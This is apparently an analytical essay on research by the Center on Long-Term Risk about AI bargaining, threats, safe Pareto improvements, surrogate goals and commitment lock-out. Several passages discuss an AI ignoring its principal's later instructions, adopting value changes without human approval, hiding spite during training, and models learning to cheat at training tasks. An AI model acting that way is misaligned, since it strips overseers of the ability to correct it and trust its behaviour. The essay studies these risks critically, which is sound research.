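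These results support Shah on the calculations. They are also some evidence that more capable models converge on similar attitudes, although CLR cites work arguing that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves. It is less clear what the models are converging on. According to comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, evidential decision theory and a rival, functional decision theory, agree on nearly all the questions. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse evidential decision theory.

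When an agent faces threats, the most important thing is whether it sticks to a policy that seemed best in advance. Bob's agent needs to do this when Alice has irrevocably committed herself and refusing has become worse than giving in. Only a few questions in the set test for this, though its developers tentatively plan to add more. We can therefore conclude from a nearly perfect score that a model understands the theories, but we learn little about whether it would hold firm against Alice.

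### Why it matters that answers can be checked

AI has made much clearer progress in mathematics, including on problems mathematicians had been unable to solve. It can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Systems that can do this should have little trouble with the mathematics in the papers on SPIs.

Automatic checking helps an AI become good at mathematics and helps people trust the results. Developers can give a model millions of problems and reward only the proofs that pass. The model can try many approaches to a hard problem and discard those that fail. Mathematicians can rely on a proof that none of them has read in full.

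Mistakes also come to light sooner in mathematics than in strategic reasoning. A proof checker will reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign, but an equally small mistake in an argument about how rivals will react to an offer might go unnoticed until somebody relies on the argument.

Much of the work on bargaining is of this second sort. A computer could check the proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues that players expect to gain from renegotiation programs, but not whether real AIs would share the proof's assumption that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

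CLR describes another question that a proof checker could not settle. A rival will accept a peaceful fallback only if the fallback does not lead the other side to demand more. This condition can be defined precisely in at least two ways. Under "participation independence", an agent demands what it would have demanded if the rival had not taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the rival would not take part.

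An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose it expects its rival to accept a fallback, so it demands 60% of a resource and keeps to that demand even if the rival refuses. Had it known that the rival would refuse, it would have been more cautious and demanded 50%. A computer can confirm that this agent meets one condition and not the other, but it can't determine which condition a wary rival should insist on. Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though CLR says the precise argument for it is less clear.

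Shah thought that having a ground truth to check against probably helps but is not tremendously important. People make progress in philosophy without one, and AI trained on good human arguments may too. But a person using the AI still needs a way to judge whether to trust its advice, because if developers reward a model for arguments that people find convincing, it may become more convincing without being right more often.

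### Handing over the research

CLR hopes to delegate some of its research to AI assistants. It expects that it will be difficult to learn which tasks an assistant can do reliably when researchers cannot quickly check its work, and to give the assistant data and tools suited to the subject.

CLR is developing a benchmark to find out which tasks are safe to delegate. One task is to reproduce its researchers' unpublished results, including finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims. The researchers can compare the model's answers with their own, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Other tasks are to notice when a document confuses two ideas, to separate serious objections from ones that only sound plausible, and to turn informal arguments into proofs. CLR also plans to collect arguments that look compelling but contain subtle flaws, since a busy researcher is most likely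 to accept these.

For now, CLR is having its human researchers handle the questions it considers urgent, such as when agents would individually choose an SPI. It would leave other questions to AI, including how an agent's attitude to decision theory affects its willingness to use SPIs.

This division of labour follows advice from Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays for CLR. They argued that researchers should think now about how to use aligned assistants to reduce conflict, and give low priority to questions that the assistants could answer later. The deferral argument is strongest here. Even if it does not show that all research on threats is redundant, it does show that people can leave many questions to the assistants.

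### When intent alignment is enough

Clifton and colleagues asked what research on conflict could add to alignment research. They focused on conflict that an AI's principal would not have endorsed on reflection when deploying the AI. They excluded wars that people tell their AIs to start, because those are a problem of human motives.

Intent-aligned AIs would end up in such a conflict only if two things went wrong. First, an AI would have to lack some ability it needs to cooperate, or misunderstand what its principal wants in dealings with others. Second, consulting the principal would have to fail to prevent the conflict. These conditions are hard to meet together, because an AI that is trying to do what its principal wants should ask before doing anything irreversible.

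Clifton and colleagues described several ways it could still happen. A catastrophe might leave the human overseers unable to answer. The AI might have unintentionally corrupted their preferences, so they approve something they would once have rejected. Or people might already have settled on a design that cannot make the necessary commitments or disclosures.

An AI can also misjudge how bad a particular conflict would be for its principal, Bob, or how Bob would want to reason about a difficult bargaining problem. Bob may never have considered the second question, in which case asking him what he wants will not help the AI much.

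Having to consult Bob also makes it harder for the successor to carry out a good idea. Suppose it recommends a surrogate goal and Bob agrees. Once Alice threatens to burn her money, Bob will be tempted to tell the agent to refuse, and an agent that always does what he currently wants will obey. To make the surrogate goal credible, Bob has to let the agent ignore some of his later instructions, and alignment researchers have good reasons to be wary of an AI that does that.

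The premise that the successor is free to act is therefore hard to reconcile with a common picture of alignment, in which people can always correct their AI. Bob might get around this by giving a third party control over this one policy, or by making his instructions public and binding, as the parliaments did in the desert story. But he would have to understand and accept the reason for binding himself before Alice made her threat.

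Clifton proposes a manual for the overseers of aligned AI, with advice on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. One piece of advice might be to keep an AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences at all. The manual would only have to start people and their AIs off well enough that further thought improved their decisions, and keep them from making catastrophic commitments in the meantime. This would not require a complete theory of bargaining. The manual could be useful even if the AI became an excellent negotiator, because the overseers would still have to decide whether to take the AI's advice.

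### Counterparts that do not respond sensibly

The successor will also have to deal with AIs that other people built or that nobody controls. Some remedies can work even if those AIs are selfish. For example, a selfish threatener should be willing to redirect its threat to a surrogate goal, provided it understands that it loses nothing by doing so.

But the other side may not understand the situation so well. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, drops the usual assumption that agents predict one another's commitments accurately. It describes an AI that wants to adopt a sophisticated policy but cannot yet prove that it has done so. In the meantime, a rival might commit to a high demand to try to influence it. The AI can discourage this by cutting itself off from news of the rival's commitments. The rival may do the same for the same reason, and then neither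 will foresee a clash.

Being better at inspecting one another would help AIs, but each also has to know that it is inspecting a true copy of its rival. Theoretical work on agents that read each other's code has done little to explain how an AI could get enough evidence of this.

A capable successor could still find ways to make clashes less destructive. A reader of CLR's model suggested replacing all-or-nothing commitments with proportional punishments. Suppose each side demands 51% of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. If both sides end up with x%, then x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so x is 47 and the clash wastes 6% of the resource instead of all of it.

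The same rule wastes more when the demands are further apart. If both sides demand 60%, x = 40 − 0.5 × (60 − x), so each keeps only 20% and they waste 60% of the resource. The rule also depends on both sides using it, because the successor's restraint saves nothing if the other side responds to any clash by destroying everything.

Some counterparts may be less interested in a settlement. Clifton describes "unforgiving" agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything less than their preferred outcome. If two of them want different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to. An agent that likes taking risks is also more willing to fight. Clifton considers the extreme cases unlikely, but milder versions make every other cause of conflict worse.

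The number of counterparts matters too. If the successor faces ten powerful AIs, and each independently has a 95% chance of responding sensibly, the chance that all ten respond sensibly is about 60%. Better bargaining by the successor cannot fully make up for the risk that at least one does not, so research on threats may do more good by influencing how other developers train their AIs.

### Making misaligned AI less spiteful

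If alignment fails, there will be no aligned AI to solve the problem. Clifton and colleagues argue that people might still be able to make a misaligned AI less likely to start conflicts, and so prevent outcomes worse than extinction. They hope developers can influence broad traits, such as whether the AI becomes spiteful, but do not expect anyone to control in detail how it bargains.

Even slight spite can make a surrogate goal fail. In an earlier example, the advertisements cost Alice $100 and did $1,500 of damage to Bob. Suppose she values each dollar that Bob loses at one cent. The advertisements then cost her only $85 overall, so she will prefer them to burning $100. Bob's surrogate goal fails unless he makes the substitute at least 15% cheaper for her. If she values his losses at more than about seven cents on the dollar, she will want to run the advertisements anyway, so her threat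 becomes a warning, which a surrogate goal cannot deflect.

Spite can arise when developers select AIs by comparing them with one another. Suppose one agent earns 10 points and its rival earns 9, but sabotaging the rival would lower the agent's score to 9 and the rival's to 6. The agent's lead would then grow from 1 point to 3. Training that rewards the size of the lead will favour sabotage, and an agent that starts out sabotaging rivals to win may come to want to harm them as an end in itself.

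Clifton and colleagues argue that developers can predict this tendency without knowing what goals the AI will acquire. They imagine two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers. If the overseers repeatedly keep whichever system earns more reward, each system gains by lowering the other's reward. A system might end up caring about human approval or about something that merely accompanies approval in training, but the pressure to harm its rival is the same either way. The overseers can remove that pressure by no longer rewarding the systems competitively.

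They draw a comparison with human evolution. An observer might not have been able to predict exactly what people would come to care about, but could have predicted from the structure of the competition that people would sometimes want to help others and sometimes to harm them.

Spite is most dangerous if it extends to any counterpart the AI meets. Clifton and colleagues think this may be more likely if an AI trains in several environments that encourage spite, because a single policy of working out what others want and harming them is simpler than separate spiteful behaviour for each environment. An AI that trains alone might also learn to help or harm others, since its training can include interactions with simulated agents. Clifton and colleagues suggest rewarding helpful behaviour and punishing antisocial behaviour early in training.

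All of this has to happen before the AI starts behaving well only because it knows it is in training. After that point, an already spiteful AI could hide its spite, and changes to its rewards might alter only its visible behaviour. Spite could also come from other sources, such as human data that reflects biases people would not endorse. Developers may be reluctant to give up competitive training if it produces more capable AIs, so researchers need to find changes that reduce spite without making the AIs less capable.

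The argument about training is mostly theoretical, but researchers can test it on current models by measuring how much reward an agent will give up to harm a counterpart it has never met. Clifton and colleagues considered the origins of preferences for harming others one of the two most promising research subjects, along with guidance on how aligned AIs should bargain. They thought the two deserved some of the effort that goes into preventing AI catastrophes, but they said alignment work might be a better way to reduce conflict.

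## Early decisions that later AI could not undo

The main reply to people who would leave the problem of threats to aligned AI is that even a successor that bargains very well cannot undo irrevocable commitments made earlier on its behalf. By the time a wise successor takes over, earlier AI systems or the people in charge of them may have committed it to demands it cannot lower, forbidden it to use a remedy, or given its rivals a reason to refuse one.

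DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), analyses this danger as it affects safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). It focuses mainly on lock-out, meaning an early decision that removes the means or the incentive to use a safer way of bargaining later. In implementation lock-out, the successor no longer has the means to use an SPI. In incentive lock-out, all the parties could still use one, but some no longer want to.

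### Losing the means

A hasty commitment is the simplest cause of implementation lock-out. In an earlier example, two AIs each built a successor that had to demand 60% of a resource. Those successors might understand SPIs better than anyone alive today, but if their only instruction is to demand 60%, they cannot agree to anything else. With little extra effort, their makers could have kept the demand and added a peaceful fallback, as in a renegotiation program, if they had thought of it.

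In DiGiovanni's example, developers who have not thought much about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by strictly forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. Most people would consider this rule prudent. In ordinary times it does little harm, because the AI can explain why it wants a surrogate goal and people can approve it. Then a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The developers' AI survives and may still face rivals that can threaten what it cares about. However clearly it sees the need for a surrogate goal, it cannot adopt one because nobody is left to approve the change.

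DiGiovanni suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal if it cannot possibly consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether people were really out of reach. An AI with bad values could abuse either judgement, and would even gain some freedom by making people unreachable. Developers could avoid much of this risk by approving in advance a particular surrogate goal and the circumstances in which the AI may adopt it.

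The rule may also allow the AI to use a concession-equivalent policy. Such a policy only requires an agent to respond to threats as though it had a surrogate goal, so the AI might be able to adopt one without changing its values. It would then have to convince its rivals that it would follow the policy, which they may find harder to verify than a new goal.

In DiGiovanni's example, the exception applies only after the worst has happened to humanity, although s-risks would remain. Less extreme versions seem more likely to matter. An AI that needs approval may be unable to get it in time if a crisis between AIs lasts only minutes or communications fail.

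Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. It takes priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. An AI could follow this principle and still adopt a surrogate goal that its overseers approved. The problem in DiGiovanni's example arises because the overseers never considered the question while the AI could still ask them.

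### Losing the incentive

CLR recognises that expecting a peaceful fallback may tempt an agent to demand more, and that rivals will refuse to take part if they foresee this. Economists call this temptation moral hazard, and it is also why a driver with full insurance may take less care.

The 60% example shows how strong this effect can be. Without a fallback, a clash destroys the whole resource, so demanding 60% is better for one AI, A, than proposing an equal split only if A is more than 83% sure that the other, B, will yield. If a fallback leaves each side with 40% after a clash, and B yields with probability p, demanding 60% gives A an average of 0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p), which is more than half whenever p is above 50%.

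If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will yield to a demand for 60% of the resource, it expects to get 42% from that demand without the fallback and 54% with it. So A will propose an equal split if it knows that B will not take part in the SPI, and demand 60% if it expects B to take part. B turns out to be stubborn and insists on half.

| What A expects | What B does | A's demand | B's share |
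|---|---|---|---|
| B will take part | Takes part | 60% | 40% |
| B will take part | Refuses | 60% | 0% |
| B will not take part | Refuses | 50% | 50% |

A satisfies participation independence, because it makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. Once A has demanded 60%, taking part gets B 40% instead of nothing. CLR argues for the condition on the grounds that, if A meets it, agreeing to the SPI leaves B's bargaining position no worse than refusing would.

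But A violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that B would not take part. B would have been better off if A had never expected it to cooperate. An AI in B's position might therefore build a reputation for refusing SPIs, or commit to refusing them. If other AIs reason the same way, nobody will use SPIs even though they remain technically possible.

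A could prevent this by always bargaining as if there were no fallback. It would then demand 50% in all three cases, and B would have no reason to hide its willingness to take part. But A expects to get 4 percentage points less of the resource under this policy, so it needs a reason to keep to the policy and a way to prove to B that it has done so.

Researchers have not settled whether an AI needs both participation independence and foreknowledge independence. In the model that DiGiovanni published with Clifton and Macé, players choose their programs independently, so A's demand cannot react to B's decision and participation independence holds automatically. Together with the model's assumptions about beliefs, this is enough for each player to prefer an SPI. But the model takes the players' expectations as given, whereas B's complaint is about how A came to expect B to participate. If AIs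 can influence what others expect of them long before they bargain, the case for requiring foreknowledge independence is stronger.

DiGiovanni sees another advantage in foreknowledge independence. Some AIs may never use SPIs, and an AI that has raised its demands because it counts on an SPI as a fallback will clash with those AIs more often. In the table, this is the case where B refuses and both get nothing. If A had bargained as though it could not rely on an SPI, adding one would at least not have made this conflict more likely.

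Agents may also refuse safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) because they want to signal aggressiveness. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website lists this as an obstacle to SPIs, alongside the incentive to demand more and disagreement over which SPI to choose. An AI that turns down every fallback shows that it is ready to risk a real war, and some opponents may yield as a result. If an early AI builds a reputation this way, its successor may be reluctant to accept a fallback for fear of looking weak.

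### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

Bob can cause an incentive lock-out by doing things in the wrong order, even if he makes no threat or demand. In the worked example with surrogate goals, leaving the market costs Bob $80 and the advertisements do him $300 of damage. His agent gives in 70% of the time, and Alice expects to gain $26 by threatening it.

Suppose Bob plans to give the agent a surrogate goal next year and expects that refusing threats will then do him no harm. He therefore first trains the agent to give in only 50% of the time, then adds the surrogate goal. The agent treats threats against the surrogate goal the same as threats against its original goal, as it should. But Alice expects to lose $10 by making either threat, and she can trace that loss to Bob's plan to adopt a surrogate goal.

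She therefore has a reason to oppose surrogate goals, for example by committing, before Bob finishes training the agent, to threaten only his reputation. If she does, Bob's expected loss is 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $300 = $190, compared with $146 if he had never heard of surrogate goals and had left the agent giving in 70% of the time.

Reversing the order avoids this problem. If the agent already dreads burnt money as much as harm to Bob before it decides how often to give in, refusing is as bad by its own standards as it would have been for Bob, so it has the same reasons to choose 70%. In DiGiovanni's terms, an agent with a stake in the threats sets the demands. If the demands come first, the person setting them knows that the threats will not hurt.

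Oesterheld gives a longer-term version of this problem, which CLR quotes in its agenda. A person plans to let an AI manage their resources in twenty years and to give it a surrogate goal. Knowing this, they make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI systems, and so they use the surrogate goal to bargain harder before they have adopted it.

This matters for deferral because an aligned successor could add a surrogate goal instantly but could not change the order of events. It would also have trouble proving that its makers had not counted on the surrogate goal when they made earlier decisions. The successor could try to repair the damage by working out what its makers would have done without counting on the goal, then reverting to that. This should work if the earlier decisions are reversible and rivals accept the reconstruction. It will not work if the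 makers have already made irrevocable commitments or rivals have committed themselves in response.

CLR says only that surrogate goals "arguably" have to come before other bargaining commitments. The claim looks more plausible if AIs must satisfy foreknowledge independence. Timing would become a priority if the assumptions behind other SPIs proved doubtful and surrogate goals did not depend on them. It is also unclear which decisions count as bargaining commitments. If training a model to negotiate firmly is one, many developers may have made such commitments without realising it.

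Some SPIs may require early action for a different reason. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may find it harder to incentivise each other to use SPIs once one side has committed itself. If so, a developer that waits for the theory to mature could lose the option because another party committed first.

### Attitudes that may not correct themselves

An AI can change how it makes decisions, but it has to judge the change using its current decision process. So greater intelligence may not lead different AIs to the same decision theory, just as it may not lead them to the same goals.

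Suppose a rival studied an AI last year, predicted that it would accept any share of a pie of 10, and irrevocably committed to offering 1. This year the AI redesigns itself. If it follows causal decision theory, it will make itself reject unfair offers from new rivals, because they will offer more if they can see that it does this. But it will still accept 1 from the old rival, because nothing it does now can change last year's prediction.

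An AI that follows updateless decision theory refuses the old rival's offer too, even though refusing now loses it 1, because a rival that foresaw the refusal would have had reason to offer more. Each AI is mistaken by the standards of the other's theory, since the updateless AI gives up 1 for no gain and the AI that follows causal decision theory has made itself easy to exploit. Better reasoning would help each AI apply its own theory but would not show either that its theory was wrong.

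An AI's decision theory could also affect its willingness to use SPIs. For example, an AI that follows evidential decision theory may take part in an SPI partly because its participation is evidence that similar AIs will take part too. DiGiovanni therefore asks whether later systems' incentives might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and people, even if nobody has made those attitudes permanent.

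This form of lock-out needs fairly special conditions, because the rival in the example had to predict the AI's behaviour before the AI redesigned itself. An AI that redesigns itself before any such rival has studied it can prepare for all of them, even if it follows causal decision theory. An AI might also be able to hide its history, so that an old rival could not tell whether its prediction still applied. Of the routes to lock-out described here, this one gives AI companies the least reason to act now, and CLR would leave the subject to AI assistants.

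### What CLR asks of AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wants AI companies to keep safe Pareto improvements available where this takes little effort. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR reported that it had started drafting policies to propose to the companies. It planned to turn these into practical requests in 2026, with advice from its contacts at the companies. For now, CLR explicitly avoids pushing for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

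Part of the plan is to test whether models make or recommend commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for one. For example, Bob might tell a model to draft an irrevocable vow to fight Alice whatever she offers. A model would fail the test if it did so without mentioning a less drastic way to be firm. CLR may share the results with safety teams at AI companies and help them design remedies. It also wants to find out whether models do better when given good material about SPIs along with the task.

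Another part is a checklist that people and AIs could consult before making important decisions. To write it, CLR plans to first collect scenarios in which SPIs become unavailable, then look for simple warning signs. The examples so far suggest a few, such as a commitment that leaves no room for a fallback, a rule that requires approval from people the AI can no longer reach, or a developer taking a harder line because it expects to adopt a surrogate goal later.

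CLR would abandon the checklist if most of the risk turned out to come from commitment races, which a list of warning signs could not stop, or if people and AIs could avoid most mistakes just by knowing more about SPIs. Even then, the scenarios would be useful for designing tests and might persuade companies to include good explanations of SPIs in their training data.

CLR also plans to write a clear case aimed at AI companies' technical staff, who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments but may not know the theory. It would include historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy without necessarily killing him. CLR intends to discuss where these comparisons fail. One weakness is that an army whose champion lost could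 still attack, so single combat depended on both sides keeping their word.

With these requests, CLR focuses more on keeping SPIs possible than on getting AIs to adopt them early. It considers this less controversial to ask for, but accepts that even if SPIs remain possible, conflict could break out before anyone uses one.

How hard the requests are to meet depends on the unsettled theory. If it is enough to avoid irrevocable commitments that leave no room for a fallback, a company can comply by adding a few clauses. If its AI must also satisfy foreknowledge independence, the company may have to show that the prospect of an SPI never influenced its earlier decisions about bargaining. Few companies could do that easily, and finding out whether the condition is necessary is one of CLR's priorities.

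### Whether general caution would be enough

All these cases are thought experiments, and nobody has yet observed a lock-out of this kind. Developers also revise their rules often. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, replaced an earlier list of principles. A bad rule causes a lock-out only if it is still in force when powerful AIs start making irreversible commitments, or if it has already changed what rivals expect. Researchers therefore have reason to prepare good advice before AIs start making such commitments, but little reason to think that most of today's rules are dangerous.

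Careful AI may also avoid the mistakes, since an aligned AI should consult its principal before committing itself to an unconditional demand. This argument is strong against the simplest form of implementation lock-out, but weaker if the AI believes a rival is about to commit first, because waiting may then mean accepting 40%. It also doesn't help with decisions people made before the careful AI existed.

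General caution about irreversible acts might prevent much of the remaining risk, even if no one learned about SPIs. A developer could train its AI to avoid permanent commitments and to let its successors revise its decisions. Developers have many other reasons to want this, so specialists in threats would need to show what they could add. CLR's tests could provide some evidence if they compared models told only to be cautious with models also given material on SPIs.

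The specialists' best examples are decisions that already look cautious. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without approval as a precaution against an irreversible mistake, and they would not expect this rule to remove a way of avoiding conflict. Bob would not consider his training choices irrevocable either, because he can always retrain his agent. He would need to know something about surrogate goals to see that the order of those choices mattered.

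Waiting can also rule out good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) says it is widely held that consequential or long-lasting agreements should be delayed, but argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. Two countries might each have an even chance of gaining control of an enormously valuable resource. If both would rather have half for certain than gamble for all of it, they can agree now to share it. Once they know who has won, the winner has no selfish reason to agree. A general policy of postponing permanent agreements would prevent this one, so developers who adopt such a policy need a way to recognise agreements that cannot wait.

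## How the research itself could do harm

If early decisions about bargaining can be irreversible, bad advice about them could lead to an irreversible mistake. Researchers who study threats want to change how agents bargain, and the other side will react to the change. A remedy can therefore leave people worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

### Bolder demands and more clashes

Protections against threats can make both AIs and threateners bolder. An AI that expects a peaceful fallback may demand more than it otherwise would. With surrogate goals, the discount that gets Alice to switch to burning money could also attract people who would not otherwise have threatened Bob.

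In the earlier example where Bob's agent gives in to half of all threats, an ordinary threat costs him $190 on average, and a threat to burn money costs him $40. If the surrogate goal deflects every threat, Bob is better off unless it leads to more than 4.75 times as many threats. If the advertisements would do $3,000 of damage instead of $300, he would be better off even with 38 times as many.

Baumann found a similar trade-off when he modelled threateners who have private information. If the target makes its loss of bargaining power too small, it can't be confident that threats will be aimed at the surrogate goal. Sometimes no discount is worthwhile, but a surrogate goal may still be worth adopting if the threatened harm is large enough.

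Research on resisting extortion could also do harm by changing how firmly AIs bargain. Suppose two AIs each independently insist on 60% of a resource one time in five, and both get nothing if they both insist, which happens 4% of the time. If advice about resisting extortion leads both developers to train firmer agents, which insist two times in five, they clash 16% of the time. Training an AI always to yield would prevent the clashes, but a rival that found out could demand 90%.

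The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) favours safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) partly because, under the main kinds, each side makes the same demands as before, so the SPI itself neither causes more clashes nor makes anyone easier to exploit. But agents may still raise their demands if they expect an SPI to be available.

A remedy should be designed to leave bargaining power unchanged, but promoting it could still do harm. A company that learned about surrogate goals from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) might train its AI to bargain harder before adopting one. CLR reported in its review of 2025 that it had studied when promoting safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) might undermine them.

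### Caution in the wrong place

Some remedies, including surrogate goals, are commitments. If a safety team penalises a model whenever it recommends an irrevocable commitment, the model may learn to avoid reckless ones, but it may also advise a user to postpone giving their agent a surrogate goal until after the agent has started bargaining, when it could be too late.

CLR recognises that training against hasty commitments could delay useful ones. Partly for this reason, it plans to test for narrow errors in reasoning instead of judging a model's whole style of bargaining. For example, a model might call an arrangement an SPI even though it leaves one side worse off. Researchers can correct that mistake without deciding how tough an AI should be. They would have to decide this to create a general score for cooperativeness, and a bad decision would affect every model trained on the score.

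Even a narrow correction could change how an AI bargains. A model that refuses fallbacks because it misunderstands them may seem determined to its rivals and get better terms. Correcting the misunderstanding would remove that advantage. This risk seems smaller than the risk of retraining the model's whole approach to conflict, but CLR says it still needs to think more about limiting side effects.

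A surrogate goal could also change how an agent behaves when there is no threat. Bob's agent might only waste some of his money, but a much more powerful agent might try to control what everyone does with their money. Oesterheld and colleagues kept such side effects small in language models by having them check for a threat first, but this safeguard works only as well as the agent recognises threats.

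### Knowledge that threateners could use

A threatener needs to know what the target fears and how to make the threat believable. Researchers who want to prevent threats study both, so their work could help threateners. An explanation of why targets doubt threats also suggests how to remove that doubt. Campaigns about s-risks could show a threatener which outcomes people would give up most to avoid. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea, even one that is already public.

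Much of this knowledge is hard to keep secret. Schelling and Ellsberg described the main ways to make a threat credible more than sixty years ago, and it is common knowledge that people fear torture. A superintelligent threatener could probably work out the rest. New publications would do more harm if they helped less capable threateners or gave a developer the idea of extorting its rivals.

Research on how training makes an AI spiteful is more sensitive, because someone could use the findings to make an AI spiteful on purpose. CLR has investigated whether models trained on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss become spiteful in other settings. It had not published the results when it wrote its 2025 review.

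Related work suggests that publishing can also help defenders. CLR contributed to the original paper on "emergent misalignment", which showed that models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can take on broadly malicious personas. People could learn from the paper how to produce a malicious model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others also followed it up. CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for influencing what models learn from such training. Anthropic found that the technique could stop models that learn to cheat at their training tasks from becoming more broadly misaligned.

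CLR has similar concerns about its benchmark for AI research on SPIs, because a company that trained models on it might improve the models' conceptual reasoning in general. For now, CLR plans to use the benchmark only internally. The disadvantage is that models may stay poor at the kind of reasoning that CLR hopes to delegate to them.

### Deciding when to intervene

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) uses the term "strategic readiness" for research on when and how to act against s-risks without making them worse. In February 2025, CLR's *2025 Plans* described this as a new agenda. The methods included scenario planning, modelling the effects of possible interventions, and "nearcasting", which means forecasting on the assumption that the crucial events happen soon, in a world much like today's.

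For 2026, CLR planned to work out under what conditions it could safely apply its work on SPIs and model personas, and which real-world developments would show that those conditions had been met. For example, CLR might wait to promote surrogate goals until rival AIs could verify them. Waiting could avoid a premature intervention, but some SPIs may work only if agents adopt them early.

DiGiovanni's short public memo *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) explains one of the tools, a framework that distinguishes two ways an intervention can fail. He credits the framework to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if the change it aims at would be good. It has implementation robustness if it would bring about that change without side effects that might outweigh the benefit.

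Researchers who aim to reduce the number of threats carried out could succeed by teaching every target to give in. Extortionists would then control more of the world's resources, so the aim itself may be wrong. If researchers instead promote surrogate goals and developers respond by training more stubborn agents, the aim may be fine but the implementation fails. DiGiovanni warns that people can easily check for one kind of robustness and forget the other.

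### Whether anyone can know the long-run effects

DiGiovanni has also made a much broader argument that applies to his own work on SPIs. He argues that we are unaware of many possible consequences of our actions and understand others only roughly, and that we are therefore never justified in preferring one action to another because of its total effects on everyone, including people in the far future. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. People can still have other reasons to act, such as a duty to keep a promise.

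The argument relies on imprecise credences, which represent a belief by multiple probabilities instead of a single number. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests trying to choose one set of probabilities and, if the choice among many seems arbitrary, including them all. Under the maximality rule, one action then counts as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every included set.

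Suppose a research programme has a 1 to 5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a 1 to 4 in a million chance of causing an equally bad one. If the two probabilities can vary independently, the programme's net effect could be anything from reducing the chance of catastrophe by 4 in a million to increasing it by 3 in a million. The maximality rule therefore doesn't favour either funding the programme or leaving it unfunded. Improving the programme's net effect by 1 in a million wouldn't change this, because the range would still run from a reduction of 5 in a million to an increase of 2 in a million.

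DiGiovanni thinks we can't assume that unknown effects cancel out, because we have reasons to suspect that they are not symmetrical. For instance, the considerations people happen to discover may be a biased sample. A questioner had given the example of an urn of biased coins, each black on one side and grey on the other. For every coin biased towards black, another is equally biased towards grey, so a coin drawn at random and tossed has exactly a half chance of landing grey. DiGiovanni agrees about the urn but thinks unknown effects lack its symmetry.

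Another questioner doubted that new discoveries often reverse people's conclusions, and asked for a clear example. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to reduce beef consumption. People may eat chicken instead, and since a chicken provides much less meat than a cow, more animals may suffer. The questioner replied that this concern was years old, so campaigners who ignored it had misjudged a known risk. In the questioner's experience, debates in effective altruism had mostly become more precise since 2016, without large surprises. DiGiovanni answered that people can know of a risk in outline without understanding how it would come about. That is true, but if every misjudged risk counts as unawareness, it is hard to use historical evidence against his argument.

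A competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reports that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed" and that they did not award a special prize of up to $50,000. The judges were DiGiovanni himself, Clifton and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, so their verdict is not an independent test of the argument.

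The first-prize essay argued that even the maximality rule can exclude some actions. Suppose action A is worth 10 on one view of the future and 0 on another, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both views, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 on average on each view, so choosing C is a mistake. One judge replied that ruling out actions like C gives little support to the remaining ones, because an action that is best on one view may be terrible on another.

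Vinding (2026), a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that a single dissenting set of probabilities can turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposes that justification comes in degrees. One simple measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The research programme above ranges from −3 to 4, with a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 3.5, so it has a slight advantage of about 0.14 over doing nothing, which scores zero. If it ranged from −1 to 9, the advantage would be 0.8.

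DiGiovanni responds that the ends of the range are too vague to show whether the possible benefits are larger than the possible harms. Vinding accepts that large, uncertain side effects weaken a comparison but does not see why they would make it impossible. Vinding's view seems closer to how people have to make decisions, but his measure still needs numbers that nobody can estimate well for research on threats. Changing the worst case above from −3 to −5 would reverse the result.

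### Does this count equally against other alignment work?

In *Quotes*, his collection of warnings about AI safety work, DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the benefits and harms of an intervention to reduce existential risk from AI precisely enough to say, without making an arbitrary choice, whether it is good on balance. He applies this cluelessness even to donations for malaria nets. Because it is so general, it gives no reason to move money from research on threats to another part of alignment.

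These warnings are about mainstream alignment and governance work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says that alignment research could give people a false sense of security or lead them to drop an approach that would have worked. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, discusses a tradeoff in AI governance, where having fewer companies makes coordination and regulation easier but concentrates power in very few hands.

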